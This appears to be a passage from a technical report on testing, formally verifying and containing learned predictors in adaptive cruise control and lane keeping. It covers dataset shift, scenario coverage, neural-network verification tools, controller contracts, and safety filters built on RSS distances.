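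Almost all the networks trained on highD were more than 95% accurate on other highD recordings, but none reached 35% on NGSIM. On average, they lost 72% of their original accuracy. De Candido had balanced the data to make a third of the scenarios lane keeping, so the networks may have done little better on NGSIM than always predicting "stays in lane".

The accuracy of networks trained on NGSIM fell by only 25% on average when they were tested on highD. But these networks were less accurate to begin with, perhaps because the balanced NGSIM set had only 1,500 scenarios, compared with 6,822 for highD.

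Traffic was faster in highD, the German set, than in NGSIM, the American one, where the distances between vehicles were much shorter. Before balancing, right lane changes were more common than left ones in highD, but only about a third as common as left ones in NGSIM. To test whether the sets differed systematically, De Candido trained another network to tell which set a recording came from. It was right 97% of the time. When he split a single set into two halves, the network did no better than chance at telling them apart.

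Both datasets could fall within the same operational design domain, such as daytime motorway driving with clear lane markings. A developer could therefore test on highD, report 95% accuracy within the design domain, and sell a predictor that fails on American motorways in the same domain.

Giving more weight to the slow, dense traffic in highD would help only if German and American drivers behaved alike in it. They appear not to, since the movements before a left lane change differed between the two sets in De Candido's data. A gap predictor would have the same problem if drivers in one country chose shorter gaps at the same speed and in the same weather.

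Retraining on the new data can also reduce accuracy on the old data. When De Candido adapted a highD network to NGSIM in the ordinary way, it improved on NGSIM but lost much of its accuracy on highD. He reduced this drop by adding a term to the training objective that penalises changes in the network's internal representation. Developers can use this term to balance accuracy on the two datasets, but they need to repeat the old tests after every adaptation.

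This result is about predicting the movements of other vehicles. Nobody has shown losses of the same size for a predictor of ACC settings, and the BMW studies could not have found them because they trained and tested each model on the same driver.

### Situation coverage and the search for rare scenarios

Situation coverage is a systematic way to check whether a test has left out any combination of conditions. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma et al., 2025) applies it to problems with car cameras. The paper lists 22 factors, such as a scratched lens, low light and a distorting windscreen, and gives each two or three possible states. It sorts the factors into five groups and enumerates the combinations within each group, leaving out those that experts consider impossible.

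This gives grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations. Each situation becomes part of a safety requirement. For a lane detector, one requirement might be that the heading error stay below 0.5° when the lens is slightly scratched and there is no other defect.

The five grids have 252 situations in total, so 300 tests in each would make 75,600 tests. But conditions from different groups can coincide, such as a scratched lens and low light, and combining all five grids gives more than 80 million situations, far too many to test individually. Shahbeigi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave the choice of the most critical situations to future work. Their position paper reports no measurements, so it does not show that a system tested this way has fewer failures. The grids also describe only the camera, so they would not include a misleading tar seam on the road.

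A developer can search for situations that cause failures instead of enumerating situations. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) uses a language model for this search. The model writes a scenario, a second model criticises it, and the system runs the revised version in a simulator. Depending on the result, the first model then writes a similar scenario or a different one.

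In the experiment, a simulated robot had to visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. The experiment compared scenarios generated by the language model with those from two random generators, using 512 scenarios from each method and running each one 50 times. The robot succeeded in roughly 80% of runs with the random layouts and less often with the language model's. In the worst case, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, the robot collided 89 times in 50 runs.

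Judging by the robot's scores, the language model's typical scenario was somewhat easier than a random one, but its scenarios led to more extreme failures. They are therefore useful for finding faults, but not for estimating a failure rate, because nobody knows how often such layouts would occur in practice. A generator can also produce impossible cases. When the researchers left the description of the environment out of the instructions, the model made obstacles larger than the rules allowed. Nobody has yet reported a comparable experiment with a gap predictor, though the same loop could search for combinations of speed, weather and road type that make the predictor choose a short gap.

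### Can coverage replace distance?

Engineers disagree about whether testing enough scenarios can replace driving enough miles. The case for scenarios is partly practical, because driving hundreds of millions of miles is expensive and exposes the public to an unproven system, and most of those miles are uneventful. Elgharbawy and colleagues describe proving safety through field tests during development as an unsolved challenge, and propose adding test scenarios as new ones appear in field data.

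Zhao and colleagues object that coverage does not measure the remaining risk. A developer can test every cell in a grid and still not know how often the car will crash, since coverage depends on how continuous quantities such as speed were divided into cells. Finding more faults does not necessarily make a car much safer either. They cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years. Removing many such faults may improve safety less than removing one that causes a failure every five years.

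Supporters of scenarios can reply that ordinary driving is also a poor way to find dangerous faults in rare conditions. Zhao and colleagues accept this, and their model shows when each method is better. Suppose a predictor has one fault, which causes a failure in 0.5% of the cases in one context class. The developer has 10,000 tests and 100 classes. Testing every class equally gives 100 tests in the faulty one, and the chance of finding the fault is

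1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ = 39%

Testing by distance instead samples each class in proportion to how often it occurs. A faulty class that makes up 0.1% of driving gets about 10 tests, which give only a 5% chance of finding the fault, while one that makes up 20% gets about 2,000 tests, which are almost certain to find it. The two methods are equally likely to find the fault when the class makes up 1% of driving, which is its equal share among 100 classes.

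A fault in the common class also causes 200 times as many failures on the road. Equal coverage has a 61% chance of missing it, so a developer who relied on coverage alone could repair several rare faults and leave the most harmful one in place. Giving common classes more tests avoids this but requires an operational profile, which normally comes from recording ordinary driving.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what a test is for. Scenarios are usually better for finding faults in rare conditions, while a claim about the failure rate needs either representative driving or scenario results with reliable weights. A manufacturer of a gap predictor can get both the representative driving data and the weights fairly easily, because its existing cars already record how often each context occurs and which gap drivers choose. For a lane detector, the recordings can provide the weights, but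 someone still has to determine where the lane was.

Neither method can demonstrate the lowest failure rates before release. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that combining test driving with other verification may support stronger claims, but that it is still an open question how to combine them in a statistically sound way.

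## Proving properties of the predictor and the controller together

A test checks one input at a time. A proof can cover every input in a range, including combinations that no test car has met, but engineers must first write the requirement as a formula over signals the car has. They can't do this for "the predicted context is correct", because the true context is not among the signals. They can do it for "in rain above 25 m/s, the gap is never shorter than setting 3" once they choose a signal that stands for rain:

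wipers on and v > 25 m/s ⟹ setting ≥ 3

If the four settings are again 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 s, setting 3 is 1.8 s. The formula doesn't refer to what the driver wants, so it restricts a tailgater's model as much as a cautious driver's. But it depends on the wipers being on, so a driver who leaves them off in drizzle gets no protection from it.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes similar requirements that Collins Aerospace contributed for networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some are if-then rules like the one above. Others require monotonicity, which for a gap predictor could mean that heavier rain never shortens the gap if all else stays equal. A third group requires robustness, which could mean that a small change in a sensor reading never shifts the gap by more than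 one setting.

### Decision trees and ensembles

A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes-or-no tests to a leaf, which holds the answer. To prove a rule, a program checks for each leaf whether any input that reaches it could also meet the rule's condition. If so, the leaf's answer must satisfy the rule. Here is a small gap predictor with five leaves.

| Tests on the way to the leaf | Setting | Rain rule |
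|---|---|---|
| Wipers off, speed up to 33 m/s | 1 | does not apply |
| Wipers off, speed above 33 m/s | 2 | does not apply |
| Wipers on, speed above 28 m/s | 4 | satisfied |
| Wipers on, speed up to 28 m/s, light traffic | 3 | satisfied |
| Wipers on, speed up to 28 m/s, dense traffic | 2 | violated between 25 and 28 m/s |

The last leaf provides a counterexample, such as 27 m/s in dense traffic with the wipers on. The developer can change that leaf's output to setting 3 and repeat the check, which then proves the rule for every input. The checking time grows in proportion to the number of leaves, so a computer can check a tree with thousands of them almost instantly.

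In a random forest, which Segler used in his larger study, each input reaches one leaf in every tree. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, there are 32¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, combinations of leaves. Most are impossible because the tests leading to those leaves contradict each other, but there are too many combinations for a program to check one by one.

The program can instead take the lowest answer from each tree and combine those. Suppose a forest averages the time gaps from two trees, and the average must be at least 1.8 s in rain. Up to 30 m/s, the first tree gives 1.6 s and the second gives 2.0 s. Above 30 m/s, they give 2.2 s and 1.4 s. The lowest answers, 1.6 s and 1.4 s, average 1.5 s, which is below the minimum, but no single speed produces both. If the program splits the speed range at 30 m/s and repeats the calculation on each side, it gets 1.8 s both times and the proof succeeds. A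 large forest may need a great many splits.

### Support vector machines

How hard it is to prove a rule for a support vector machine, the classifier in the first BMW study, depends on the shape of its boundary. If the boundary is flat, the machine multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and chooses a class by the sign of the sum. Suppose it chooses between settings 3 and 1 with the score

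s = 0.1v + 2r − 3

where r is the rain intensity from 0 to 1 and a positive score means setting 3. For speeds from 25 to 40 m/s and a rain intensity of at least 0.3, the score is lowest at v = 25 and r = 0.3, where it is 0.1. The machine therefore prefers setting 3 throughout this range.

With four settings, developers often train one machine for each of the six pairs and combine their votes. Four proofs are enough to show that the vote picks setting 3 or 4 everywhere in the range. If settings 3 and 4 each beat settings 1 and 2 throughout the range, they get at least two votes each, while settings 1 and 2 get at most one each.

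With a curved boundary, the score is usually a sum of terms, one for each of many stored training examples, and each term shrinks with distance from its example. A program can bound every term over a range of inputs and add the bounds, but different terms reach their extremes at different inputs, so the total is too loose, as with the forest. Splitting the range helps less here because the models in the BMW studies take up to 30 signals as input, and halving the range of each of 30 signals once creates more than a billion pieces.

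### Neural networks

Most current verification tools are for neural networks. They combine bound propagation, which carries the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, with splitting. A tiny network shows how this works. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The true maximum of y is 1.

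The simplest method tracks only the lowest and highest values at each point. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs at most 1 and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high, because the first ReLU outputs 1 only when x₂ is small, and the second only when x₂ is large.

Splitting the range of x₂ at 0.5 tightens the upper bound on y to 1.5. In the lower half, the first term is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5. In the upper half, these limits are swapped. Splitting the range into n equal pieces gives a bound of 1 + 1/n, so four pieces give 1.25.

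Better tools keep track of how each value depends on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5

Here x₂ cancels out, and the bound is 1.5 without any splitting. A tool can also split on whether each ReLU's input is positive. If both are, y = 2x₁ − 1. If only one is, y equals x₁ − x₂ or x₁ + x₂ − 1, and if neither is, y is 0. None of these exceeds 1, so checking these four cases gives the exact answer. A network with 100 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, but good bounds let a tool check most of them in large groups.

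To prove the rain rule for a network that scores the four settings, a tool has to show that setting 3 or 4 scores highest whenever the wipers are on and the speed is above 25 m/s. The network's size is unlikely to be the obstacle. A standard benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance uses networks with five inputs and 300 neurons. According to Ladner and colleagues, proofs on it originally took from seconds to days, and the 2026 competition allowed less than two minutes for each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and the rest by counterexample.

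The tools contain errors. Eight of the 13 entrants gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. One early-stage tool did so 955 times, and the winner did so once. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but a car's processor rounds, so a result very close to the limit can change with the hardware or software library. A developer can reduce both risks by running two independent tools and proving the rule with a margin. For example, the proof could show that setting 3 or 4 wins by more than any plausible rounding error.

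### Following the car over time

The rain rule concerns a single prediction, but whether the car keeps its distance depends on how the controller responds over many seconds. Reachability analysis tracks every possible sequence of states at once. It starts with a set of states, such as a distance of 44 to 46 m and a closing speed of 0 to 1 m/s. After 0.1 s, if the speeds stay constant, the distance is between 43.9 and 46 m. The tool bounds the controller's acceleration over the current set, computes a new set that contains every possible next state, then repeats both steps from that new set.

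The computed sets contain every state the car can reach, and may contain some it can't. If none of them includes a collision, the car is safe over the period. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the car may be unable to reach that collision. A tool that stores only a range for each variable loses the relationships between variables, such as the shortest distances occurring at the highest closing speeds, so its sets tend to grow with every step.

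Adaptive cruise control is a standard test case. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) defines it for a yearly competition between tools that verify neural controllers. A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car travelling at about 30 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind a slightly faster one. The lead car then brakes at about 2 m/s². For the next 5 s, the distance between the cars must stay above 10 m plus 1.4 s times the following car's speed.

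Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, ran six tools on a version of this problem that advances in steps of 0.1 s. Their own tool, CLIPPER, proved the property in 0.5 s. Immrax took 10 s, OvertPoly 12 s, CORA 60 s and OVERTVerify 111 s, while CROWN-Reach was inconclusive. CLIPPER is faster because it puts the network and the cars' motion into one chain of linear bounds, so it can split either where the bounds are too loose.

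These times are impressive, but the property is easy to satisfy. If the following car held 30.2 m/s for the whole 5 s, the smallest possible starting gap of 79 m would shrink to about 67 m, and the rule requires only 52 m. The proof mainly rules out absurd behaviour, such as accelerating hard towards the lead car. The time gap is one of the network's five inputs, but the benchmark fixes it at 1.4 s, so the result doesn't cover a context predictor that changes it. Larger problems are still difficult, and none of the six tools solved the quadrotor benchmark, which has 12 state variables.

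A proof over 5 s also doesn't cover what happens after that. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) removed the time limit for driving in a single lane. They looked for a condition on speed and distance that is true at the start and that every permitted command preserves. If such a condition also excludes collisions, the car is safe for a trip of any length. Their proof, checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, allows reaction time and braking force to vary within bounds.

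The proof yields a formula that distinguishes safe commands from unsafe ones. When Prebet and colleagues checked two trained networks against it, they found many counterexamples. They also found that the simulator used for training did not match the written description of the driving task, so a network could learn behaviour that was acceptable in the simulator but unsafe under the description.

### A contract between predictor and controller

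Engineers can verify the predictor and the controller separately by giving each a contract. The controller's contract has the form "if the prediction error stays below e, the gap stays positive". Engineers prove this for the controller, then show that the predictor keeps its error below e.

Suppose that the right setting in rain is 2.2 s, which is 66 m at 30 m/s, and that the lead car brakes at no more than 5 m/s² on the wet road. It then stops in 90 m. The ACC in the earlier hard-stop example needs 143.6 m, so the gap must be at least 53.6 m. The contract therefore holds for

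e < (66 − 53.6)/30 ≈ 0.41 s

The two cars stop 0.4 m apart if the time gap is one setting too short (1.8 s) and collide if it is two settings too short (1.4 s). The rain rule keeps the predictor at 1.8 s or more, so at 30 m/s, checking the tree's leaves would seem to complete the proof.

As the car brakes, its speed falls below 25 m/s, where the rain rule no longer applies and the predictor may choose setting 1. The desired distance then drops, and the control law releases the brakes halfway through the stop. Neither the leaf check nor the braking calculation can find this fault alone. The developer has to extend the rule to lower speeds or prevent the predictor from shortening the gap while the car is braking, and then include that restriction in the contract.

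### CoCoSaFe

*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) presents CoCoSaFe, the most detailed application of contracts to driver assistance code. The method verifies a controller's C++ code instead of a simplified description of it. Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues developed it at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich and the University of York, while Nenchev was working at BMW.

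CoCoSaFe first separates ACC from lane keeping. The two affect each other because a car can take a bend only up to a certain speed:

v ≤ √(gμ/κ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ the friction between tyres and road, and κ the curvature of the bend. With μ = 0.8, a bend with a radius of 167 m allows 36 m/s, and one with a radius of 6.7 m allows 7 m/s. The ACC must respect this limit and may assume that lane keeping stays within a permitted range of curvature. Lane keeping may in turn assume that the speed stays within its range. Engineers can then verify each function separately.

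For each function, Nenchev and colleagues computed a safe set. From every state in the set, at least one permitted command keeps the car in the set, even in the worst case the model allows for the lead car or the road. The verifier then only has to check one 0.2 s step, because if the controller's command keeps the car in the set from every state in it, the car can never leave. The researchers computed ten sets for ACC, covering different curvatures, in 0.2 to 6 minutes each, and 13 sets for lane keeping, covering different speeds, in about 30 seconds each.

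They used CBMC for ordinary code. It searches all executions up to a fixed number of loop repetitions and also finds errors such as integer overflows. CBMC did not finish on the neural controller within the one-hour time limit, so they split that task into three steps. First, they ran CBMC on the real network for two chosen states. Then they ran it on the surrounding code, with a three-neuron stand-in for the network. Finally, they checked the real network with Marabou, a specialised verifier.

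| Controller | Function | Lines of code | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching proportional | ACC | 10 | unsafe | 3.0 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | ACC | 15 | unsafe | 5.1 |
| Model-predictive | ACC | 5,521 | proved safe | 6.1 |
| Neural network | ACC | 1,672 | unsafe | 21.4 |
| Proportional-integral | Lane keeping | 8 | unsafe | 2.5 |
| Geometric | Lane keeping | 12 | unsafe | 4.9 |
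| Model-predictive | Lane keeping | 1,521 | proved safe | 7.8 |

At first, the only controllers that passed were the two model-predictive ones, which plan several steps ahead using a model of the car and its limits. The geometric controller also passed after the researchers doubled one of its gains. Verifying the neural controller took 21.4 minutes. Marabou ran for only about a minute of that, and the rest was for the code around the network.

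CoCoSaFe can therefore handle a neural ACC, but it has not yet proved one safe. The network had 30 hidden neurons and 151 parameters. In its counterexample, the lead car braked while the gap was too short, and the network commanded nearly full braking, which was not enough. Of the four ACC designs, only the model-predictive one received the lead car's acceleration as an input. The study included no neural lane keeper.

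The published ACC results apply to a set speed of 130 km/h and a desired time gap of 1.8 s. A context predictor would change the time gap during driving, and the method can be extended to this case because the safe set does not depend on the chosen gap. If the controller keeps the car in the safe set under each of the four settings, it also does so however the setting changes from step to step, as long as the controller stores nothing between steps. The four proofs for the model-predictive ACC would take about six minutes each. They would cover every possible error of the predictor, because they would allow it to choose any of the four settings at any step.

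The guarantee holds only for the assumed traffic. In the model, the lead car never brakes harder than 2 m/s² and the following car can brake at 4 m/s². If the lead car could brake at 8 m/s², the following car would need a gap of at least 81 m at 130 km/h, but a time gap of 1.8 s gives only 65 m. The proof would then fail for any controller that followed at the desired gap.

The model also assumes perfect perception and low-level controllers that carry out commands properly. The safe set can account for some errors in both. *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (2025), for example, computes safe sets for ACC that account for a disturbance and delayed commands. Every added uncertainty makes the safe set smaller, so fewer controllers pass.

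### The trouble with lane detection

Correct behavior is much harder to specify for a lane detection network than for a gap predictor. The lane's true position is not a simple function of the pixels, so engineers can't write a formula for "the detected lane is correct". They can require robustness, for example that the estimated heading changes by less than 0.5° if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. A detector that meets this requirement has stable output but can still be wrong, for example if it consistently follows a tar seam instead of the lane marking.

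Even robustness is difficult to prove for images. Ladner and colleagues report on a network for 32-by-32-pixel images, trained specifically to make proofs easier. It classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove for only 66.0% of the test images that the answer stays correct when every pixel changes by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. Another benchmark rotates the camera, but only by about 0.00025°. In the earlier calibration experiment, camera tilt was uncertain by about a third of a degree, more than a thousand times as much.

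Neither CoCoSaFe nor the 12 benchmarks that Akinwande and colleagues used contain a lane detector. The alternative is to treat the detector as a black box with a limited error and prove a contract for the steering. Take a lane keeper that commands the curvature

κ = −(y/900 + ψ/15)

where y is the car's offset from the lane centre in metres and ψ its heading relative to the lane in radians. Suppose that the estimate of ψ is wrong by δ, which may vary over time. At 30 m/s on a straight road, the offset then follows

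y″ + 2y′ + y = −60δ

This equation describes a motion that returns to the centre without overshooting. If the car starts centred and |δ| never exceeds e, the offset never exceeds 60e metres. The car in the earlier example had 0.8 m to spare on each side, so it stays in its lane if the heading error stays below 0.8/60 = 0.0133 radians, or 0.76°.

### Where the error bound comes from

The steering proof is simple and complete, but it doesn't show that the detector's error stays below 0.76°. Only tests can support that bound. In the earlier conformal example, the 99% interval for the heading was about ±1°, so the detector there would not meet the contract at that level.

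Even a detector that met the contract would give a weaker guarantee than it seems to. The contract requires the error to stay within the bound at every step, so the developer has to divide the accepted risk among the steps, as in conformal prediction for a stretch of driving. A 1% risk over 5 s, or 50 estimates, leaves 0.02% per estimate. The contract also doesn't cover the tar seam, because it bounds only the error in the heading, and the seam makes the estimated offset wrong as well.

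A critic could conclude that the proof adds little, because all the uncertainty has moved into the assumption. Fränzle, in *What to verify if your driving functions depend on machine learning?*, suggests using both kinds of evidence by combining statistical guarantees for the learned component with the structure of the whole system and constraints from the physical world, and verifying the result as one safety problem. In his view, conventional safety mechanisms bridge the gap between how well perception performs and how safe the car must be. The proposal is a one-paragraph abstract without results.

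Physical constraints limit the effect of brief errors in the lane keeper. The car can't move sideways instantly, so a 5° heading error that lasts for a single 0.1 s step shifts it by less than 0.2 m. A brief error far above the 0.76° limit is therefore harmless. The developer can replace the condition on every estimate with a weaker one on persistent errors, which should be rarer. But tests must then measure how often errors persist, because errors in successive frames are not independent.

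Aniculaesei, Vorwald and colleagues developed a combination of this kind in *Architecture-based Hybrid Approach to Verify Safety-critical Automotive System Functions* (2021). They estimate the range of uncertain values from data and use formal proof for the deterministic parts of the software. In their small example, an input lies between −1 and 10 with a probability of 75%. The first module turns this into an estimate between 0 and 11. Working backwards from the safety requirement, they derive the range that the remaining module can accept, and the estimate falls within it. The requirement therefore holds with 75% confidence, which the proof preserves but can't raise.

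A developer can prove that a car with ACC keeps its distance without making any statistical claim about the predictor, by verifying the ACC for every gap setting the predictor might choose. The proof then depends only on assumptions about the sensors, the brakes and how hard the lead car can brake. Lane keeping does need a bound on the predictor's error, because no controller can keep a car in its lane if the estimated lane can be anywhere.

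## Containing wrong predictions while driving

Engineers finish most tests and proofs before a car goes on sale, but some wrong predictions will still go undetected. The harm they can cause depends mainly on which commands the developer lets the predictor change, by how much, and whether anything else checks the result.

### Suggestion, clamp or direct control

A predictor might wrongly pick a 1.0 s gap at 30 m/s in rain, when the driver wants 2.2 s. If the predictor can only make suggestions, the car displays a message and keeps the old gap until the driver agrees. A driver who agrees at least knows that the gap is about to shrink. But a driver who has accepted fifty sensible suggestions may accept the next one without thinking, and reading the message takes the driver's eyes off the road.

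If the predictor changes the setting itself, a fixed rule can clamp the result:

applied gap = the larger of the predicted gap and the minimum safe gap

With a minimum time gap of 1.8 s in rain, the wrong prediction leads to a following distance of 54 m instead of 30 m. In the earlier hard-stop example, the ACC alone would still hit the lead car, but full braking would prevent the collision if it began within 3.5 s. At 30 m, it would have to begin within 1.75 s. The clamp restricts a tailgater's model in the same way.

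The clamp needs a source of weather data separate from the predictor. Otherwise, if the predictor fails to detect rain, the error both shortens the gap and lowers the minimum. A developer can connect the clamp directly to the rain sensor, or use one minimum for all weather and accept longer gaps than necessary on dry roads.

With direct control, the model outputs an acceleration, so there is no gap setting to clamp. A safety filter then has to check every command against the current traffic.

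Lane keeping has no equivalent of the longer following gap in adaptive cruise control. A developer can limit how sharply the system steers, but this only delays the car's departure from the lane. A false sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² takes a centred car to the lane line in 0.7 s, and one of 0.5 m/s² takes it there in 1.8 s. A limit of 0.5 m/s² would also prevent the car from following a bend with a radius of 600 m, which requires 1.5 m/s² at 30 m/s. The limit therefore has to apply to how far the steering departs from the road's expected curvature, which must come from a separate source such as a map.

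### Three architectural patterns

*Architectural patterns for cross-domain personalised automotive functions* (Kugele, Segler and Hubregtsen, 2020) compares three ways to build a learned model into a vehicle function: concurrent learning, end-to-end learning and user shadow learning.

In end-to-end learning, one model normally turns sensor data into the command, as in the learned acceleration controller that Segler described. Engineers can test or verify the model only as a whole, or filter its output. In concurrent learning, a learned component works alongside a conventional one. Engineers can check the conventional part separately, but they must also check the logic that combines the two outputs.

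In user shadow learning, the model learns only how the user operates the function, and the function itself doesn't change. A predicted gap can then reach the ACC in the same form as a press of the gap button, so engineers can reuse their existing evidence that the ACC handles each setting correctly.

When a learned model sets the ACC gap, the function still needs a clamp and a limit on when and how often the setting can change. The evidence for the original function depends on the driver changing the gap occasionally and knowing about it. A model could change it every few seconds, or while the car is braking, without the driver noticing. Kugele and colleagues recommend user shadow learning because, in their view, safety constraints do not affect it in the way they usually affect artificial intelligence in cars, but that claim is too strong for ACC.

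Kugele and colleagues recommend one model per domain as a compromise between a single model for the whole car, which is complex to design, and a separate model for every function, which takes a lot of computing power. Functions in the same domain can then fail together, which makes wrong predictions harder to contain. If a shared driver-assistance model fails to detect rain, it could both shorten the gap to the car ahead and leave the daytime lane detector running.

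### A safety filter, step by step

A safety filter sits between the controller and the brakes and engine. In every cycle, perhaps ten times a second, it does the following:

1. It reads the proposed acceleration, the distance to the lead vehicle and both speeds.
2. It calculates where the two vehicles would be after the proposed command.
3. It compares the resulting distance with the minimum safe distance at those speeds.
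4. If the distance is sufficient, it passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes the closest command that keeps the car safe, or brakes if there is none.

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017, provides a formula for the minimum distance:

d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

Here v is the car's own speed and ρ is its response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at b. Meanwhile, the lead vehicle brakes at b_lead, the hardest braking the developer considers reasonable to expect. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

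For example, let both vehicles travel at 30 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and b_lead = 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then

15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3 ≈ 39 m

or a time gap of 1.3 s. Suppose the car is following at 42 m when the predictor changes the gap to 1.0 s. The control law from the start of the report commands an acceleration of 0.6 m/s², and the filter allows it at first. As the distance approaches 39 m, the filter reduces the command, so the car settles at roughly that distance instead of 30 m.

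The filter must be able to brake harder than the ACC normally does. If it were limited to the comfortable 3.5 m/s² of the earlier example, the minimum would be 96 m.

When another car cuts in 30 m ahead at the same speed, the gap is immediately below the minimum safe distance. RSS then requires the following car to brake at 6 m/s² or more after its response time, until the distance is safe again. Braking this hard at every cut-in would endanger the traffic behind. A developer who chooses gentler braking accepts that the car will spend some time below the minimum distance.

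### What the filter has to know

The filter doesn't require the context that the predictor estimates, but it depends on several other quantities. The table shows how changing one assumption in the example affects the minimum distance.

| Changed assumption | Minimum distance at 30 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 m | 1.3 s |
| Lead vehicle brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 20 m | 0.7 s |
| Lead vehicle is travelling at 29 m/s | 43 m | 1.4 s |
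| Response time is 1 s | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| Own car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s |

The car's own braking has the largest effect, and it depends on friction, tyres, load and slope. A car cannot measure the available friction directly while its tyres are gripping normally, so it must estimate it or assume a low value. If the filter assumes 6 m/s² on a wet road where the car can manage only 4 m/s², it allows half the distance the car needs.

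Such errors made safety filters fail in two simulations. In *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021), an ACC whose safety controller used an inaccurate vehicle model broke its safety constraint after about 7 s. In *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024), the estimated speed of the lead car was uncertain, and the ordinary safety controller let the following car get closer than the safe distance.

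Both papers used a Gaussian process to learn the error from data, then tightened the safety constraint to allow for the remaining uncertainty. The corrected controller in the 2021 simulation satisfied the constraint throughout. But to collect the data, the researchers ran the simulated car until it violated the constraint, then retrained and repeated the run. A developer can't collect data this way on a public road. The correction also makes the filter depend on a learned model.

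All these calculations also assume that the sensors have detected the lead vehicle. If the ACC does not respond to a stationary car, as happened with BlueCruise at motorway speed, a filter cannot keep the vehicle a safe distance from it.

### A personalised ACC with a predictive filter

*Gaussian Process-Based Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines a safety filter with a model that has direct control. The model is a Gaussian process that uses the gap and the speeds of both vehicles to predict the acceleration a particular driver would choose. A minute of recordings, sampled ten times a second, was enough to train it. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, but the controller doesn't use this estimate.

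The filter looks several steps ahead. It searches for the sequence of accelerations that differs least from the model's, measured by the sum of the squared changes, while keeping every predicted state safe. If s is the gap and c the speed at which the car is closing in on the lead vehicle, a state is safe when

s > c²/(2 × 3)

where 3 m/s² is the car's assumed braking. With a closing speed of 6 m/s, the gap has to be more than 6 m.

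At equal speeds, c is zero and the filter accepts any gap above zero, because it assumes that the lead vehicle will hold its speed. It would allow a 5 m gap at 30 m/s, where the RSS example requires 39 m. If the lead vehicle then braked at 8 m/s² and the following car immediately braked at 3 m/s², they would collide after 1.4 s. The filter's guarantee is correct under its assumptions, which also include instant response to commands, but it doesn't cover hard braking by the lead vehicle.

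Wang and colleagues tested the system with four people in a driving simulator. Each person supervised 200-second trips and pressed a pedal whenever the controller's driving felt uncomfortable. They overrode the personalised controller for 4.9% of the trip on average, compared with 12.4% and 33.2% for two standard controllers. One driver said he intervened when the car fell too far behind and he expected others to cut in. These results suggest that personalisation improves comfort, but they don't show how often the filter changed a command or whether it prevented a crash.

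### What run-time monitors have achieved

A run-time monitor checks the predictor's inputs or outputs, or the car's behaviour, and flags likely errors. It can use the confidence estimates described earlier or be a separate model trained on past failures. Three studies indicate roughly how well separate monitors work, although all three concern perception or automated driving, not predictors of ACC settings.

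*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) presents a monitor for a camera-based object detector. Its inputs are the weather, road type, time of day, and image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur. During training, the monitor groups similar conditions and learns a rule for each group. The rules are fuzzy, meaning that an image can belong partly to a group. If conditions resemble those of a group in which the detector is unreliable, the monitor predicts that the detector will miss something.

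Training produced ten groups, two of which were unreliable, including one of dark city streets on clear nights. Salvi and colleagues excluded both from the operational design domain and tested the monitor on the remaining validation images, of which there were about 2,300. They counted a detector's miss as hazardous if the object was in the region ahead where a stopped car would lead to a collision.

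The fuzzy monitor caught none of the hazardous misses. A neural network trained for the same task caught about 85% of them but raised false alarms on 77% of the images, so a car that acted on its alarms would rarely use the detector. Only about one image in 200 contained a hazardous miss, so these detection rates are based on roughly a dozen images.

Salvi and colleagues argue that their fuzzy monitor had little left to improve because they had already removed the worst conditions. That is plausible, but they claim in their abstract that it increases safety more than other monitors, and it had the smallest safety gain of all those tested. Its rules look more useful for deciding where a detector should operate than for raising alarms while it operates.

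*Enabling Context Prediction Architectures in Intelligent Vehicle Platforms* (Shafaei, 2022) develops crash prediction networks, which predict whether a proposed driving action will lead to a collision. The examples came from a driving agent, trained by trial and error, that crashed repeatedly in a simulator. One network uses the current images from three cameras, and a second uses the last ten sets of images to account for movement. If a network predicts a collision, the car is supposed to enter a fail-safe mode, which Shafaei left for other work to define.

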